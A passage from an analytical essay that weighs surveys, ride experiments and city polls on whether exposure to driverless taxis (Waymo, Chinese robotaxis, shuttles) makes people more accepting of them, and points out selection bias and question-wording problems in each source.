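Riding may win over sceptics and disappoint enthusiasts, but some of this pattern would appear even if the ride had no effect. People's answers vary from one questionnaire to the next, and someone who starts at the top of the scale can only move down. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The experiment had no comparison group that waited beside the course, so we can't tell how much of the change it explains.

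Li and colleagues also looked at whose opinions changed. People with a master's degree or higher started out more doubtful than others but were more likely to become more positive. Those who had already used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, started out more positive but were more likely to become less so. The researchers suggest that the demonstration itself may have alarmed them, though this is a guess. On one of the two laps, the car exchanged radio signals with the traffic light, so it could approach a red light without slowing down if the light was about to turn green. To an experienced driver, this may feel as if the car is about to run the light, even though it is driving safely.

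The sample was not much like the public. Most of the riders were attending the conference, about half had a master's degree or higher, and nobody strongly disagreed that the technology was safe, before or after the ride. If the 11-point improvement held for all riders, which is a generous assumption, the formula would give a shift in national opinion of 0.07 × 11, or less than 1 point.

Researchers can also learn little from a single ride about how people get used to driverless cars. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating The Future*, studied habituation by surveying 868 people in six large Chinese cities in two phases. They estimated how strongly various beliefs were linked to the intention to use driverless taxis. Interaction with the machine had the strongest link, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 means no link, followed by other people's influence (0.28) and expected usefulness (0.24).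 Anxiety about technology was linked to a weaker intention (−0.21). Over time, interaction reduced the negative effect of anxiety and helped young, urban, university-educated men more than rural women over 50.

This fits the idea that familiarity calms people. But the numbers are correlations between questionnaire answers, and anxious people may interact less with the cars because they are anxious. The finding about older rural women matters more for policy, since they are among the people early services are least likely to reach.

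### Six months of rides in Phoenix

Between September 2019 and March 2020, Phoenix's local transit agency, Valley Metro, let people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities ride repeatedly in Waymo cars through RideChoice, its subsidized taxi program. Each ride cost $3 regardless of length, and a Waymo employee was always in the car in case of trouble. Stopher, Magassy and colleagues (2021) surveyed the participants before, during and after the trial for *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*.

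Thirty participants took 1,131 Waymo rides, about 38 each, and 59% of those who answered the second survey said they were making more trips than before. Among people who had used both Waymo and the program's ordinary taxis during the trial, 70% strongly agreed that Waymo was safe, compared with 29% for the taxis.

The share of Waymo users who agreed that self-driving cars are safer than human-driven ones also rose, from 46.7% to 64.3%, and strong agreement nearly doubled. The group was small, with 14 of 30 people agreeing before the rides and 18 of 28 during the trial. Part of the change came from people who had previously had no opinion, as one would expect if riding gives people something to base an opinion on.

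Participants' willingness to ride without a human backup did not change. Between 70% and 80% were willing in each of the three surveys, including the one before the trial began. ASU News' *ASU transportation study supports expanded autonomous vehicle use* rightly lists this willingness among the trial's positive results, but the rides did not cause it. Stopher and colleagues point out that participants never rode without the backup, so they had learned little about what it would be like. The rides may have taught them little beyond what they directly experienced.

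Enthusiasm for future use seemed to fall. Before the trial, 43.1% of participants expected to use self-driving cars for most of their RideChoice trips if the service became permanent across the metropolitan area, and nobody expected never to use them. In the final survey, 33.3% expected to use them for most trips and 10.3% (four people) expected never to. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the final survey took place in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers suspect that the limited service area and the choice of pick-up points discouraged people. Waymo users also rated its reliability a little lower than that of the ordinary taxis (79.2% against 93.3%), though this difference could also be due to chance.

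All the participants were volunteers. The researchers wanted a proper comparison group but recruited too few people, so they used nine participants who never took a Waymo. They therefore warn against applying the results even to other users of the taxi program.

### A slow shuttle in Norway

The cars worked in all these trials, but a pilot in Ski, a small town outside Oslo, used a less capable vehicle. Ruter, the region's public transport authority, ran a self-driving Toyota van through a residential area there from January 2021 to February 2022, with a steward on board. The van averaged 12 kilometers an hour, braked hard and abruptly, and struggled to pass people walking their dogs at the side of the road. A human had to take over about five times per circuit. The van carried 573 passengers in a year.

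Aasvik, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2024), in *How Testing Impacts Willingness to Use and Share Autonomous Shuttles with Strangers*, surveyed 922 local people just before a shuttle pilot and 608 near its end. The share who had never heard of the area's pilots fell from 35% to 9%, but opinion did not improve. On seven-point scales, average trust in such shuttles went from 4.2 to 4.1, optimism about the technology from 4.4 to 4.2, and willingness to ride with strangers and without a steward from 4.8 to 4.6.

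None of these declines was large enough to rule out chance once the researchers had adjusted for other factors. They still warn that testing immature technology in public may make people less willing to use it later. The warning is sensible, but their data support it only weakly. A year of the pandemic separated the surveys, and about one in ten of the people they contacted responded. Only 36 people in the second survey had tried a self-driving bus, so the study is mostly about living near a disappointing vehicle rather than riding in one. It is still evidence against the idea that a visible pilot will win over a neighborhood just by being there.

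### When software decides who gets the driverless car

The strongest evidence about riding comes from a ride-hailing company that unintentionally ran something close to an experiment. In May 2022 the company introduced driverless taxis in one district of a large Chinese city, without advance notice and at ordinary prices. Customers could select a car with a human driver, a driverless car, or both in its app. When a customer selected both, the company's software sent whichever car best suited the efficiency of the whole network, regardless of the customer's tastes or past rides.

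Two customers who were equally willing to ride in a driverless car could have different experiences because only one of them happened to be near an available driverless car. Shen, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Automation*, used this to deal with the selection problem. They compared 5,813 customers who requested both driverless and human-driven cars and got at least one driverless ride with 9,407 who made the same request but only ever got human drivers. They used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups' rides in the four months before and the four months after the launch. Before the launch, the two groups' ridership had followed parallel trends.

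Customers who got a driverless car took 23.2% more rides a week with the company than they otherwise would have. The average customer rode less than once a week, so this amounts to one extra ride about every six weeks. More surprisingly, they also took 10.2% more "regular" rides, meaning rides for which they had not ticked the driverless option at all. The gains were all in the district that had the cars:

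| Change in rides per customer per week | In the driverless district | Elsewhere | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rides | +0.209 | −0.033 | +0.175 |
| Regular rides only | +0.105 | −0.033 | +0.071 |

The drop outside the district came from customers who also booked through a map app that passes requests to many ride-hailing companies. These customers used the company's own app more inside the district and less outside it. Customers who used only the company's app did not cut back outside the district. Shen and colleagues suggest that people who had enjoyed the driverless cars felt their absence as a loss and went to a competitor.

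Each request was assigned a driverless car nearly by chance, but a customer's odds of getting one at some point over four months also depended on how often they requested a ride. If each request has a one-in-five chance of bringing a driverless car, someone who asks once has a 20% chance of getting one, while someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance. The customers who got a driverless car will therefore include more people who became frequent riders after the launch for other reasons, which could explain some of the 23.2%.

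Shen and colleagues ran several checks to address this worry. In one, they paired 4,433 customers who got a driverless car with similar customers who had asked for one in the same week but got a human driver. The increase was somewhat larger in this comparison, at 0.25 rides a week. They also found that regular riding had not risen in the weeks before each customer's first driverless ride, which makes it less likely that a growing demand for taxis came first. Some doubt remains because the customers who never got a driverless car still include fewer people who went on asking for one.

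The evidence for a rise in regular rides is weaker than the evidence for a rise in total rides. When the researchers compared the driverless riders with 5,252 similar customers who had never asked for a driverless car, total rides again rose clearly, but the overall increase in regular rides shrank to almost nothing, although an increase remained inside the district. So there is good evidence that people came back to the service, but mixed evidence that driverless rides create extra work for human drivers.

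The study also measures demand, not opinion. People may ride more because they trust the cars, because they like having no driver to talk to, or because the novelty has not worn off, though the increase lasted for the whole four months. Nobody asked them whether the city should allow more of the cars. Every customer in the main comparison had already agreed to let the company send a driverless car, so the study does not show how a ride would affect people who would never have agreed to one, who are the majority in the American surveys.

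### What riding leaves unchanged

Riders and non-riders barely differ on some questions. Three in four adults in the Heartbeat survey thought that communities should have a say in how transport systems use AI, and the same share wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were just as likely as non-riders to hold these views. But riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, to support public investment in it, and to feel safer stepping out in front of a self-driving car than in front of one driven by a person.

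Selection also complicates this comparison. If enthusiasts begin with less interest in oversight than other people, riding might have raised their interest to match everyone else's. A before-and-after test that asked about oversight could settle this, but the ride experiments asked about safety, trust and use. The simpler explanation is that people see the quality of a ride and the public's control over the cars as separate matters, because passengers learn how the car drives without learning who can order it off the road.

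If about 75% of riders want communities to have a say and 72% would be comfortable riding alone, then at least about 47% must hold both views, since the two shares add up to 147%.

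## What residents of Phoenix and San Francisco say

Support for driverless cars among San Francisco voters rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. Few people have ridden in a driverless car, so riding can explain only a small part of that change.

These figures come from *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) by GrowSF, an advocacy group in city politics. The group asked voters how strongly they supported or opposed permitting "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads and provide passenger service". The question is about legal permission, not willingness to ride.

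| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| No opinion | 6% | 4% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

The 2025 poll had 802 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the 2023 poll was about as large, chance would rarely produce a change of more than 5 points, so the 23-point rise in support is almost certainly real. Strong opposition halved and strong support doubled, while the shares with milder views barely changed.

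### Why a later poll doesn't show a fall

In May 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle published a poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit reprinted. In the poll, 42% considered self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% viewed them negatively, 39% had mixed feelings and 2% were unsure. Charting this result next to GrowSF's would make support appear to have dropped from 67% to 42% in ten months.

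That would be a mistake, mainly because the Chronicle let people say that their feelings were mixed and GrowSF did not. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run the city's transport agency, told the Chronicle that he belongs in the mixed camp. GrowSF's question would have made him choose a side or give no opinion. If we count only people who took a side, the two polls agree almost exactly:

42 ÷ (42 + 18) = 70%, and 67 ÷ (67 + 29) = 70%.

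The match doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same. Support in the Chronicle's sample could be anywhere from 42% to 81%, depending on which way the 39% lean. The questions also differ, since a person can think the cars are a bad thing and still not want the city to ban them.

In the Chronicle's poll of voters, 25% of self-described progressives viewed self-driving cars favorably, 30% unfavorably and 43% were conflicted. Among moderates, 54% were favorable and 10% unfavorable. Both groups live in the same small city and meet the same cars, so exposure probably explains little of the gap. Tumlin thinks progressives are warier of any technology that threatens jobs, which fits threat theory. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, suspects a general distrust of large companies and AI. Differences by age, sex and education were smaller.

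Nobody seems to have repeated either question since. GrowSF's *July 2026 Poll Results* (2026) cover police drones, tasers and street conditions but not driverless cars. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, according to KQED, a local broadcaster. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that some residents have begun to sour on the cars and that Mayor Daniel Lurie has backed tighter federal rules. Without a newer poll, it is unclear whether opinion has reversed or only dipped temporarily.

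### Did familiarity change San Francisco's mind?

GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes the rise in support to familiarity, arguing that most people are wary of a new technology at first but that the wariness soon fades. It concludes that the city government should embrace innovation even when it is controversial, and it gives readers a tool for writing to the Board of Supervisors. GrowSF therefore has a political reason to prefer this explanation. That doesn't make the poll wrong, and the question seems neutrally worded.

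The poll can't show whether seeing the cars changed people's opinions, because GrowSF's published results don't separate people who see them every day from people who rarely do. GrowSF also says that real-world performance won over the most vocal critics, but it interviewed a new sample each time, so it couldn't track individual critics from 2023. Some surely changed their minds, since strong opposition fell too far in 22 months for voters moving in and out of the city to explain it.

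The timing of the change in San Francisco fits poorly with a simple version of the familiarity argument. Waymo's driverless taxis first appeared there in 2021, according to KQED's *Waymos* (2025), and after about two years of seeing them, most voters opposed them. In the laboratory, the mere exposure effect is strongest early on, but in San Francisco the big gains in support came late. Perhaps there were too few cars at first for most people to get used to them, or perhaps support depended on how well the cars drove, not on how often people saw them.

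The supporters GrowSF surveyed gave reasons that fit the second possibility better. Asked in an open question why they supported the cars, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 16% that they were safer than ride-hailing services and 18% that they were dependable or efficient. Still, people are often unaware that repetition has made them like something, and GrowSF asked supporters why they backed the cars, not why they had changed their minds.

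GrowSF also ran the first poll in September 2023, soon after a public dispute over the cars. On 10 August, California's utilities regulator had allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge fares across San Francisco at all hours. AllSides' *San Francisco's robotaxi experiment is getting out of hand* (2023) describes a six-and-a-half-hour hearing at which hundreds of residents spoke for and against. If the dispute temporarily raised opposition, some of it would have faded even if nobody had gotten used to the cars.

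Several other things changed before the second poll:

- **Cruise left.** General Motors, its owner, pulled out of the business after a Cruise car seriously injured a pedestrian in October 2023. GrowSF itself says that incidents involving Cruise fed the early scepticism. A voter who opposed driverless cars in 2023 may have been thinking of Cruise, and a voter who supported them in 2025 was almost certainly thinking of Waymo.
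- **Anyone could ride.** Waymo ended its San Francisco waiting list in June 2024.
- **The fleet grew.** By December 2025 it was large enough for more than 1,500 Waymo cars to stall in one power cut, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.
- **The safety record got longer.** By October 2025 Waymo had driven nearly 30 million miles in the city.
- **City hall became friendlier.** In 2025 the new mayor opened the city's main street to the cars, an event that the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles To Market Street* presents as part of reviving downtown.

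More cars and open access are both forms of exposure, so they are compatible with GrowSF's explanation. They fit less well with threat theory, which predicts more hostility as the fleet grows. Cruise's departure, by contrast, changed what voters were judging. Support from authorities, such as the mayor's, is one of Allport's conditions for successful contact, but politicians also tend to welcome things that voters already like.

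The safety record is the hardest item to judge from direct exposure, because serious crashes are so rare that a resident can't learn the crash rate by watching traffic, even after seeing thousands of Waymo cars. People who believe the cars are safer than human drivers must have got much of that belief indirectly, from news reports, advertising or friends. The local record was also less impressive than Waymo's overall record. Axios reports an independent study in which the reduction in crashes compared with human drivers ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco.

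Riding can't account for most of the change either. The national gap in comfort between riders and non-riders was about 51 points. If the gap in support was similar and riding caused all of it, about 45% of the city's voters (23 ÷ 51) would have had to take their first ride between the two polls to produce the 23-point change. San Franciscans ride far more than other Americans, but that share seems too high, and riding probably caused much less than the whole gap.

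A control city would have helped a lot. Suppose a pollster had put GrowSF's question to voters in Seattle, which is also rich, liberal and full of technology workers but had no driverless taxi service at the time. If support there had gone from 40% to 48%, the estimated effect of whatever was special about San Francisco would be

(67 − 44) − (48 − 40) = 15 points.

If Seattle had risen by 20 points, the estimated effect would be only 3 points. That estimate would still combine the effects of familiarity, Cruise's departure and the new mayor, since Seattle had neither of the last two. To separate familiarity from Cruise's departure, the pollster would also need a city that had Waymo but never had Cruise.

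National polling is the closest thing to a control. The research firm JD Power scores Americans' confidence in self-driving vehicles out of 100. The score was 37 in October 2023, after two years of decline, according to JD Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023). Its June 2026 release is titled *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*. If acceptance stalled nationally while it rose by 23 points in San Francisco, most of that rise had local causes.

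National opinion may have moved somewhat too. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25% of American adults were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars in September 2025, and its *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that 32% were the following May. That increase came after GrowSF's second poll, so it can't explain the change in San Francisco. Neither firm asked whether the cars should be allowed, so the comparison is rough. My best guess is that something local caused most of San Francisco's rise, but familiarity is only one possible cause.

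### Phoenix, the longest exposure and the thinnest polling

If familiarity produces acceptance, the effect should be clearest in Phoenix. In 2015 Arizona's governor ordered state agencies to "undertake any steps necessary" to support self-driving cars, according to Axios. Waymo began driving there within two years. It opened a service with human backup drivers in December 2018 and began offering the public driverless rides in October 2020. The service covered about 50 square miles, including part of Chandler, a suburb of about 250,000 people.

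The early evidence on opinion in Chandler is mostly anecdotal. *Acceptance of self-driving cars slow—but advancing*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes Burdick, a city spokesman, as saying that the reaction had been mainly positive, though some residents had complained about test cars repeatedly passing their homes. Burdick is hardly a neutral judge, since the city had welcomed Waymo.

For a Columbia University master's thesis, *Observations from Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Phoenix*, Montilla (2019) classified Twitter posts from within 68.5 miles of Phoenix City Hall and concluded that people there thought well of the self-driving cars. Montilla also counted Waymo cars and Ford F-Series pickups, which are among the most common vehicles in America, at a Chandler intersection for two half-hour periods in February 2019. The count is good evidence that residents met the cars often, but the posts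 are weak evidence of residents' opinions because people who post about self-driving cars are not typical residents.

Two years later, reporters for the newsletter Tech Brew visited Chandler and talked to about two dozen people in Waymo's service area. According to *In a patch of Arizona, everyone knows Waymo. But few use it*, all of them knew of Waymo, but none had ridden in its cars. One resident compared the cars to rabbits because there were so many. Almost nobody knew that the public could now hail a driverless car.

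Some residents feared a malfunction or worried about jobs, but others didn't need a taxi, because Phoenix households own about two cars on average. One local was "thoroughly impressed" by the robotaxis' driving but had never taken one. Two dozen conversations can't show how common these views are, but they show that residents can get completely used to a machine without wanting to use it, which measures of acceptance could miss.

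In July 2023, JD Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco. *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) reports that 27% of the non-riders were comfortable sharing the road with driverless taxis. Nationally, 20% were comfortable with companies testing the technology on nearby roads. The 7-point gap is weak evidence that living with the cars made people more comfortable, because the two questions differ and the 27% has a margin of error of about 6 points if half of the 408 were non-riders.

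JD Power also surveyed only people who had ridden in a driverless taxi or seen one, leaving out residents who had done neither and would have made a good comparison group. The release gives no separate figures for Phoenix. Phoenix had hosted the cars for longer, and San Francisco was in the middle of a political fight about them, so an average of the two may not reflect opinion in either city.

No independent pollster appears to have published a survey of Phoenix residents in 2025 or 2026. JD Power still covers the city in its *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study*, but it markets the study by subscription to driverless taxi operators, carmakers and insurers, who want to know how to increase ridership. The public gets only a press release. The best academic work on Phoenix is still the Valley Metro trial, whose 30 participants volunteered to ride.

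### A survey that could only give one answer

Waymo's *Seeing is believing* asks whether people accept self-driving cars more readily when they know more about them. It concludes that they do, but its Phoenix survey does not answer the question. The polling firm ALG Research interviewed more than 200 Phoenix residents for Let's Talk Autonomous Driving, which Waymo's *People in Phoenix Share Their Hopes for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a public education campaign that Waymo leads. Nearly three in four respondents supported having the cars on local roads, and 82% of those who had never ridden in one were interested in trying.

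Every respondent had identified as both informed about the technology and favorable to it, so the survey can't show whether information increases or reduces support. If information helped, 60% of informed adults in Phoenix might like the cars, compared with 30% of uninformed adults. If it hurt, those percentages might be reversed. In both cases, everyone in the sample would be informed and favorable.

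| | Informed and favorable | Informed and unfavorable | Uninformed and favorable | Uninformed and unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information helps | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Information hurts | 1,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

ALG's method takes all 200 respondents from the first column. Both versions have plenty of people in that column, and they would give much the same answers, so the researchers would reach the same conclusion whether information made people like the cars or dislike them. To test the claim, they needed people from all four columns.

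Waymo compares the result with a 2019 survey of likely voters, who were less supportive. But that survey included opponents and Waymo's left them out, so its respondents would be less supportive anyway. The title also refers to seeing, and 68% of Waymo's respondents had seen a self-driving vehicle on the road, but Waymo doesn't compare them with the 32% who hadn't.

About a quarter of the people in the survey did not say that they supported the cars on local roads, even though all of them were favorable to the technology. Waymo doesn't discuss this result.

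A later Waymo survey, *What does Metro Phoenix think of autonomous driving?*, had more than 500 respondents and no such screening, but Waymo doesn't explain how it found them. Waymo reports that 70% thought the technology would make local roads safer and that 9.3% had already been passengers.

The 9.3% looks too high. Metropolitan Phoenix has roughly 3.7 million adults, so 9.3% would be about 340,000 people. In 2021, according to Tech Brew, Waymo's app had only about 110,000 downloads worldwide, and the company was giving hundreds of rides a week. Some passengers travel on a friend's account, and Waymo expanded after 2021, but the most probable explanation is that people who had ridden with Waymo were much more likely than others to take its survey. If so, the 70% is also too high.

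### Cities with the cars and cities without them

Another approach is to compare places at the same moment. The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research project by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, surveyed more than 3,000 American consumers. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, gives the results for people inside and outside Waymo's service areas:

| Answer | In Waymo areas | Elsewhere |
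|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis should be legal | 52% | 34% |
| Parents who would let their children ride in one | 30% | 12% |
| Women who worry more about the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers | 56% | 69% |

Kothari calls this a case of seeing is believing. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) found a similar gap, with 34% of non-riders in five cities with the cars confident in them, compared with 20% of the general public. JD Power says that exposure "improves consumer confidence". But each survey was taken at a single point in time, and Waymo doesn't pick its cities at random, so neither shows that exposure caused the gap.

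Waymo mostly launches in big cities, where people were probably keener on driverless cars to begin with. A national Marist Poll survey (2025) found that 31% of people in big cities were very likely to try a driverless taxi, compared with 14% in suburbs and 9% in rural areas. That gap could explain much of the difference in acceptance between areas with and without Waymo, even if the cars had no effect on anyone. But the cars may have caused part of the gap, since some of the big-city residents Marist surveyed already lived with them.

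Living in a big city does not seem to fully explain why people in Waymo areas are more favorable to driverless taxis. In January 2026 the same research project surveyed 500 New Yorkers, and only 34% thought driverless taxis should be legal, while 45% thought they should be illegal, according to City & State's *Poll* (2026). Support was also 34% in unserved areas across the country. This is evidence that exposure increases acceptance.

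Comparing New York with Waymo's cities doesn't settle the question, because they differ in other ways. City & State notes that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has close ties to taxi drivers, who fear for their jobs. New York may lack the cars partly because its residents and politicians are less keen on them. According to City & State, exposure seems to increase comfort with the cars, but these figures don't support a much stronger conclusion. Residents of Toronto, which also has no driverless service, are similarly cautious and would accept tests only with a human at the wheel, according to *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026).

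A Texas poll also suggests that exposure increases acceptance, and its sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result. Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, which commissioned it, campaigns for stricter rules. Fox 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents in Austin said the vehicles were safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Waymo had been operating in Austin for longer than in the other two cities. But Austin is also a university town with a large technology industry, so its residents might have been more likely to trust the cars anyway. Even there, almost two-thirds of respondents didn't call them safe.

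### Why Los Angeles looks so different

Los Angeles has many Waymo cars, but its residents seem to have very little faith in them. *Rise of the Machines* (2026), from the USC Schaeffer Center, surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. Only 9% rated driverless vehicles "safe" or "very safe" from accidents, the lowest share for any form of transport. The university has no commercial stake in the answer, so this is among the more trustworthy polls. The result also seems to directly contradict San Francisco's 67%.

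Much of the contradiction comes from the questions. Only 27% of the same respondents rated private cars safe from accidents, yet hardly anyone in Los Angeles wants to ban private cars. The figure for Uber and Lyft was 12%, not significantly different from the 9% for driverless taxis. So Angelenos seem to think driverless taxis are about as dangerous as taxis with drivers, and that both are fairly dangerous. Somebody with that opinion could easily support letting driverless taxis operate.

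There is probably still some real difference between San Francisco and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, 46% of supporters gave one of the two safety reasons. If nobody gave both, about 31% of all voters (46% of the 67% who were supporters) volunteered that the cars were safer than human drivers. Few people in Los Angeles seem to think they are.

Exposure may explain part of this. San Francisco covers about 47 square miles, so it is hard to live there without seeing the cars. Los Angeles County covers about 4,000 square miles, and Waymo serves only part of it. The cars can seem to be everywhere in many neighborhoods, as LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* puts it, but millions of people in the county rarely see one. Only 5% of residents had recently used a driverless service, compared with 28% who had used Uber or Lyft. Waymo also opened to everyone in Los Angeles about five months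 later than in San Francisco.

The two samples differ too. GrowSF polled voters, while the university drew on a panel of all kinds of residents. San Franciscans are richer and more likely to have degrees, and within Los Angeles, younger people and graduates were the most likely to have used the cars. Comparing the two cities doesn't separate the effect of exposure from their other differences. We could say more about exposure if the university had asked its question separately in neighborhoods with and without Waymo service.

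The Los Angeles survey also shows that people can prefer the cars for reasons unrelated to driving. Among residents, 23% considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Most of that gap came from women, for whom the figures were 21% and 13%. For men they were 25% and 23%. A poll that asks only whether "driverless cars are safe" will mix opinions about driving with opinions about harassment and crime.

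Careless sampling can produce a bigger difference than the one between the two Californian cities. In Wuhan, Cai and Wang handed out most of their questionnaires at driverless taxi stops, and about 66% of respondents agreed that the taxis were safe. This figure is a poor basis for comparing Wuhan with Los Angeles, because people waiting for a driverless taxi have usually already decided that it is safe enough to ride.

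### Chinese cities and a baseline in Denver

A study in China is the most careful comparison of cities with and without driverless taxis, and its findings are the least favorable to the familiarity argument. Yin, Cherchi and Nettle (2023), in *Living in a City Where Automated Taxis are Operating and Using Them*, surveyed people in three large cities that had the taxis and in other large cities that did not. Respondents chose between hypothetical taxi trips that varied in price, waiting time, in-car features and customer reviews. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much each feature of a trip was worth to people.

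Living among the taxis made no difference to what people would pay for a shorter journey or wait. The researchers also found no differences between people who had used a driverless taxi and people who hadn't. A large effect of exposure on preferences should have shown up in one of these comparisons, although the service was new and the study covers only one point in time.

People's reasons for choosing a driverless taxi did differ. In cities without them, people who trusted the technology were more likely to choose one, while in cities with them, trust made no measurable difference and people who expected to enjoy the ride were more likely to choose one. One explanation is that trust matters most while a service is hypothetical, and that once the cars are running, people assume they work and care more about whether the ride is enjoyable. Residents of cities with driverless taxis would also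 pay about three times as much for good reviews on trips of under 30 minutes as residents of cities without them. This is a little surprising if seeing the cars is supposed to replace other people's opinions.

Denver could provide better evidence. In mid-August 2026, while Waymo's service there was still closed to the general public, the Colorado Polling Institute asked 400 likely voters about driverless taxis. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 58% had never ridden in one and were unlikely to, 32% had never ridden but were likely to, and 10% had already ridden. Among those who had never ridden, about 64% (58 ÷ 90) were unlikely to try.

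If the institute repeats the question in August 2027, it will have a before-and-after measure for a whole city, with the first poll taken before the public launch rather than during a controversy. It would still need polls on the same dates in a similar city without the cars for comparison. With 400 people in each poll, the 58% would have to change by at least about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance. The question also covers only willingness to ride, so it would miss the opinions of voters who will never hail a Waymo but have strong views about the ones outside their house.

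## People who share the street without choosing to

Most people who encounter a driverless taxi are outside it. Pedestrians, cyclists and neighbors put up with blocked lanes and noise under the bedroom window without getting a trip in return, as passengers do. At best they get a slightly safer road, which is hard to notice day to day. Because people encounter the cars on the street whether or not they like them, this group also includes the sceptics who are mostly missing from the ride experiments. If exposure makes even these people more accepting, that is much better evidence for contact theory than any result from passengers.

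Bystanders are in principle easier to study, because their exposure doesn't depend on their enthusiasm for the technology. But researchers have relied on volunteers, so some selection bias remains in who signs up or fills in the questionnaire.

### Twenty minutes at a crossing in Guangzhou

The closest equivalent of a ride experiment for pedestrians is *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 33 people who lived near a junction in Guangzhou where driverless taxis operate commercially. The junction has a 15-meter zebra crossing and no traffic light.

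Before the day of the experiment, participants answered questions about their habits as pedestrians, such as how often they crossed without looking or let a car go first. At the junction, an experimenter introduced a Pony.ai car, told them it drove itself, and asked how much they trusted such cars. Each participant then spent 20 minutes crossing as many times as possible, judging when it was safe to go. The Pony.ai car kept driving through the junction, and commercial driverless taxis passed at random among the buses and trucks. Afterwards, participants rated their trust again and were asked for the first time how they felt about crossing in front of such cars.

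Trust rose, and it rose more among people who felt safe crossing in front of the cars. Each extra point on the seven-point safety measure went with 0.69 points more trust before the session and 0.82 points more after it. Before the session, someone who scored 6 would therefore have 2.07 points more trust than someone who scored 3. Afterwards the gap would be 2.46 points, so the more confident person would have gained about 0.4 points more.

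The researchers measured how at ease participants felt only after the session, when they had just spent 20 minutes watching cars stop and were likely to say that crossing felt safe. Their confidence may be as much a result of the crossings as a cause of the extra trust, so the study doesn't show that the crossings mainly helped people who were already at ease.

People prone to careless crossing also trusted the cars more, though the link was weak. Chang and colleagues suggest that careless people saw more evidence of the cars' reliability because the cars responded safely to every mistake. If so, their trust should have risen more than other people's during the session, but the analysis found no such difference. A simpler explanation is that people who worry less about traffic also worry less about driverless cars. The link is still a safety concern, because people more willing to rely on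 a car to stop are also somewhat more likely to step out in front of it.

Every car in the experiment yielded, so the study covers only contact that goes well. Pony.ai supplied the car, and a safety driver sat in the front seat, although he never intervened. No comparison group answered the trust questions twice without crossing, and participants received 120 yuan (about $16.50), so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. All of them lived close to a junction that driverless taxis already used, yet after months of passing the cars, their trust jumped in 20 minutes. Either people learn more from having to deal with a car than from living near it, or part of the jump came from the experiment itself.

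### What cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh reported

Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with human drivers ready to take over, and the local cycling and walking group BikePGH soon began surveying people about the cars. For *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017), BikePGH collected 321 responses from its donor-members and 798 from the general public. It repeated the survey two years later for *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019). The safety figures in the table come from the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Bike Pittsburgh survey* (2019).

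| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,119 | 795 |
| Had met a self-driving car while cycling | 35% | 53% |
| Had met one while walking | 46% | 61% |
| Felt safe or very safe sharing the road with them | just under 60% | 61.4% |

Within each survey, people who had encountered the cars were more positive. Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, found that both pedestrians and cyclists who had encountered the cars expected larger safety benefits from the technology. Rahman, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing safety perceptions of sharing roadways with autonomous vehicles*, analyzed both waves and found that people with more exposure felt safer. Penmetsa and colleagues recommended laws that allow testing on public roads, so that more people would encounter the cars and come to like them. But a one-off survey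 can't show that encountering the cars makes people like them, since cyclists who already dislike the cars might avoid the streets where the cars drive.

The 2017 figures on support for testing are weak evidence for BikePGH's conclusion that experience makes people more accepting. Among the general public, 20% of those who had never cycled alongside a self-driving car disapproved of Pittsburgh as a test site, compared with 16% of those who had. A 4-point gap in a sample that size could easily be chance. Among BikePGH's own members, disapproval was about 10% whether or not they had cycled alongside one.

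Comparing the two waves gives a better idea of how large the effect could be. The share of people who had met a car while cycling rose by 18 points, while the share who felt safe rose by only about 1.5. If the new encounters caused the entire rise, meeting a car made about

1.5 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 8

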